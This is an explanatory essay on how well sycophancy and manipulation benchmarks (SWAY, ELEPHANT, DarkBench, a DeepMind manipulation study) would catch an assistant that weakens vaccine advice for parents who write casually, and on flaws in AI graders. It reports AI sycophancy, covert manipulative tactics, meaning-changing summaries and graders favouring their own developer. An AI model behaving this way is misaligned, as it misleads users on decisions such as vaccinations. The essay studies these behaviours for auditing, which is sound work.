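Researchers already have several tests for sycophancy and manipulation. Would any of them detect the drifting assistant, which gives weaker vaccine advice to a parent who types casually?

SWAY probably wouldn't detect steering that depends on a user's writing style in its present form, because Bhalla and Gligorić measure how much a model's answer depends on the opinion a user expresses. It would be easy to replace the opposing opinions with two writing styles, and the method needs neither an AI grader nor a correct answer. But the models reply with a single token, such as "yes" or "no", so the test would miss an assistant that tells every parent "yes, it's safe" but leaves the warnings out of its full replies to some of them.

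SWAY scores can also conceal effects or exaggerate them. The score uses the share of yes answers across a set of questions. If a model agreed with the user on half of the questions and disagreed on the rest, it would say yes to 50% of them whichever side the user took, and its score would be zero even though every answer depended on the user.

At the other extreme, Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 on one task. Bhalla and Gligorić add one millionth to each probability to avoid dividing by zero, so a model would get that score if it chose option A about 93% of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user opposed it. If it had chosen A just once in 500 opposed prompts, the score would have been about 2.7. The model clearly gives way to users a great deal, but its score is so high mostly because of the added constant.

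ELEPHANT covers more of what goes wrong in advice. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) based it on sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They count a model as socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much. Their original version covered five behaviours. Two, emotional validation and indirect language, concern wording. The other three concern content: endorsing bad conduct, suggesting only ways of coping when the user needs to act, and accepting a doubtful premise. A reply that accepted "toxin load" without question would be an example of the last.

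On open-ended requests for advice, the models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. They offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The human comparison is useful because it shows that accepting a premise is often normal. But some of the human answers are very blunt. One person, asked about a boyfriend who seemed to be lying, began with "End it." So a model could score as more sycophantic than people partly because it is more polite.

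ELEPHANT would also probably miss the drifting assistant, because it doesn't present the same problem in different writing styles. An assistant that was equally gentle with everyone could get a worse score than one that was gentle only with anxious people. One part of the benchmark does compare answers directly, by describing a conflict from each party's side and checking whether the model tells both that they did nothing wrong. Auditors could similarly compare a model's answers to the same problem written casually and formally.

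How auditors access a model also matters. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used ELEPHANT to compare consumer apps with APIs, the interfaces developers use. They combined ELEPHANT's measures into an overall rate of sycophantic answers.

| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
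| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

The differences may come from the instructions and other features that apps add, though Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause. They cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which mainly tested models through APIs. An auditor who found a model steady through its API would still have to test the app that parents use. Klem and Peters also caution that some of ELEPHANT's measures may count appropriate kindness as sycophancy. Gemini ranked as the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in about facts.

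*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of undesirable behaviour, including sycophancy and encouraging users to treat the chatbot as a friend. Another category, "sneaking", comes closer to the problem. It means changing the meaning of a text when a user asks for a summary or a rewording. For example, a chatbot might change what a vaccine leaflet says when a parent asks for it in plain words. Sneaking occurred in 79% of the relevant conversations, and sycophancy in 13%.

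Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to elicit bad behaviour and tested models from 2024 and earlier, so these figures don't describe everyday use. The benchmark also doesn't compare rewordings for different users. An assistant could summarize the leaflet accurately for one parent and badly for another, and DarkBench would average the two. Like SWAY and ELEPHANT, it doesn't measure what users believe afterwards. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and point out that this research hasn't evaluated how people perceive sycophancy.

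In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for an assigned side on public policy, investments or health supplements. One version was instructed to use manipulative tactics, and another had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Instead of talking to the model, a third group of participants read cards that argued for one side. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people would act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

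In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, and disparaging other people with more. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may resort to fear when a person is already resisting. Even so, the number of tactics and the amount of belief change are poor proxies for each other.

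Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, including false promises, social pressure and false urgency. The drifting assistant uses none of them. Style matching would also be hard to add to the list, because a grader can recognize a guilt trip from one reply but has to compare several to tell whether the advice depends on who is asking. In the experiments, the model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and the results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries. A company therefore couldn't safely assume from a study of British investors that its assistant treats American parents fairly.

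### When the grader is another model

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most of these researchers use a language model as a grader. This is reasonable for many tasks, but it's risky when separating style from substance, because the grader may confuse them too. Suppose an assistant never changes its advice, but the grader wrongly reports a change in 4% of its formal replies and 12% of its casual ones. The audit will then show an effect of 8 percentage points where there is none, and collecting more replies will make this false result look more certain.

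Balani and Panda's results contain a small example of this confusion. They told the grader to mark a reply as having shifted only in tone if its conclusion was still essentially correct. Yet the grader marked nearly all of the brutal reports on a real effect as having both a wrong conclusion and a shift only in tone. The instructions allowed it to give both marks, so they may be more at fault than the grader. Balani and Panda advise caution and cite a test of 14 AI graders, some of which gave contradictory answers up to 66% of the time when researchers reversed the wording of a question.

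A coarse scale can miss real changes. When Cheon had a grader score the replies from 0 to 3, the scores barely reflected Llama's stronger assertions of the climate consensus, described earlier. Counting particular phrases did reveal them, though a phrase count can't distinguish a firmer position from more emphatic wording.

Graders may also favour models from the same developer. Kran and colleagues used three graders and found that Gemini judged Gemini models less harshly for promoting their own brand than the graders from OpenAI and Anthropic did. Repeated tests also often give different results. Klem and Peters sent each post to the consumer apps three times, and the grader gave all three replies the same label in only 75.8% of cases. Some of that variation came from differences between the replies, not from the grader.

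A grader's average scores can be reliable even when its scores for individual replies vary widely. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite replies at seven levels, from strongly opposing the user to strongly flattering them. The grader's average scores closely followed the intended order, with a rank correlation of about .88. This held even when the researchers made the grader's choices more random, which increased the variation in its scores for individual replies about tenfold. They also tracked politeness, hedging and length separately, and these changed much less than the sycophancy scores. The grader rated the replies meant to be neutral as fairly sycophantic, so an unadapted reply isn't always a neutral baseline.

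The best way to check the grader in an audit of matching is to give it pairs of replies whose differences are already known. Human writers could make the same claims in different styles for some pairs, and different claims in the same style for others. The auditor can then estimate how often the grader mistakes style for substance by counting how often it reports changed claims in the first set. Converting every reply into a plain list of claims before comparing them should also help, provided that people check some of the lists. Rahman and colleagues took similar precautions. They didn't tell their grader which version of the assistant it was reading, had it rate every conversation three times, and then repeated the analysis with a different model.

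### Following users for months

None of the experiments described here has followed people for months while varying only how closely an assistant matches their style. The eight-week study of covert persuasion varied what the chatbot argued, so it doesn't measure the effect of style matching, which could grow or fade over months.

A long study could randomly assign volunteers to an assistant that matches their style or one with a fixed style, and ask about their beliefs at the start, after several months, and again after they stop using it. It should include questions that users raise themselves, such as what to do about a child's vaccinations, because they may care more about those answers than about a city invented by a researcher. Where possible, it should also record what people did, because whether a baby got the shots matters more than how confident the parent claims to be in the vaccination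 schedule.

People who dislike their assistant will leave. If the matched style drives away sceptical users, the remaining users will look more trusting even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Researchers should therefore try to survey everyone they originally assigned to a group, including those who quit. They also need to recruit more people, because some won't be reachable at the end. If 30% couldn't be reached, a study that needed 1,090 people per group would have to start with about 1,560.

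The assistant and its users will also change during the study. Companies update their models, and an update can change how persuasive a model is, as happened with GPT-4o. Users may pick up some of the assistant's habits, so even a fixed style may gradually come to match theirs better. Auditors would have to repeat the claim comparison throughout the study to know whether the matched assistant was still giving the same advice as the fixed one. Companies are best placed to run such a study because they control the updates and have the users, but outside researchers would need access to the replies to check the results.
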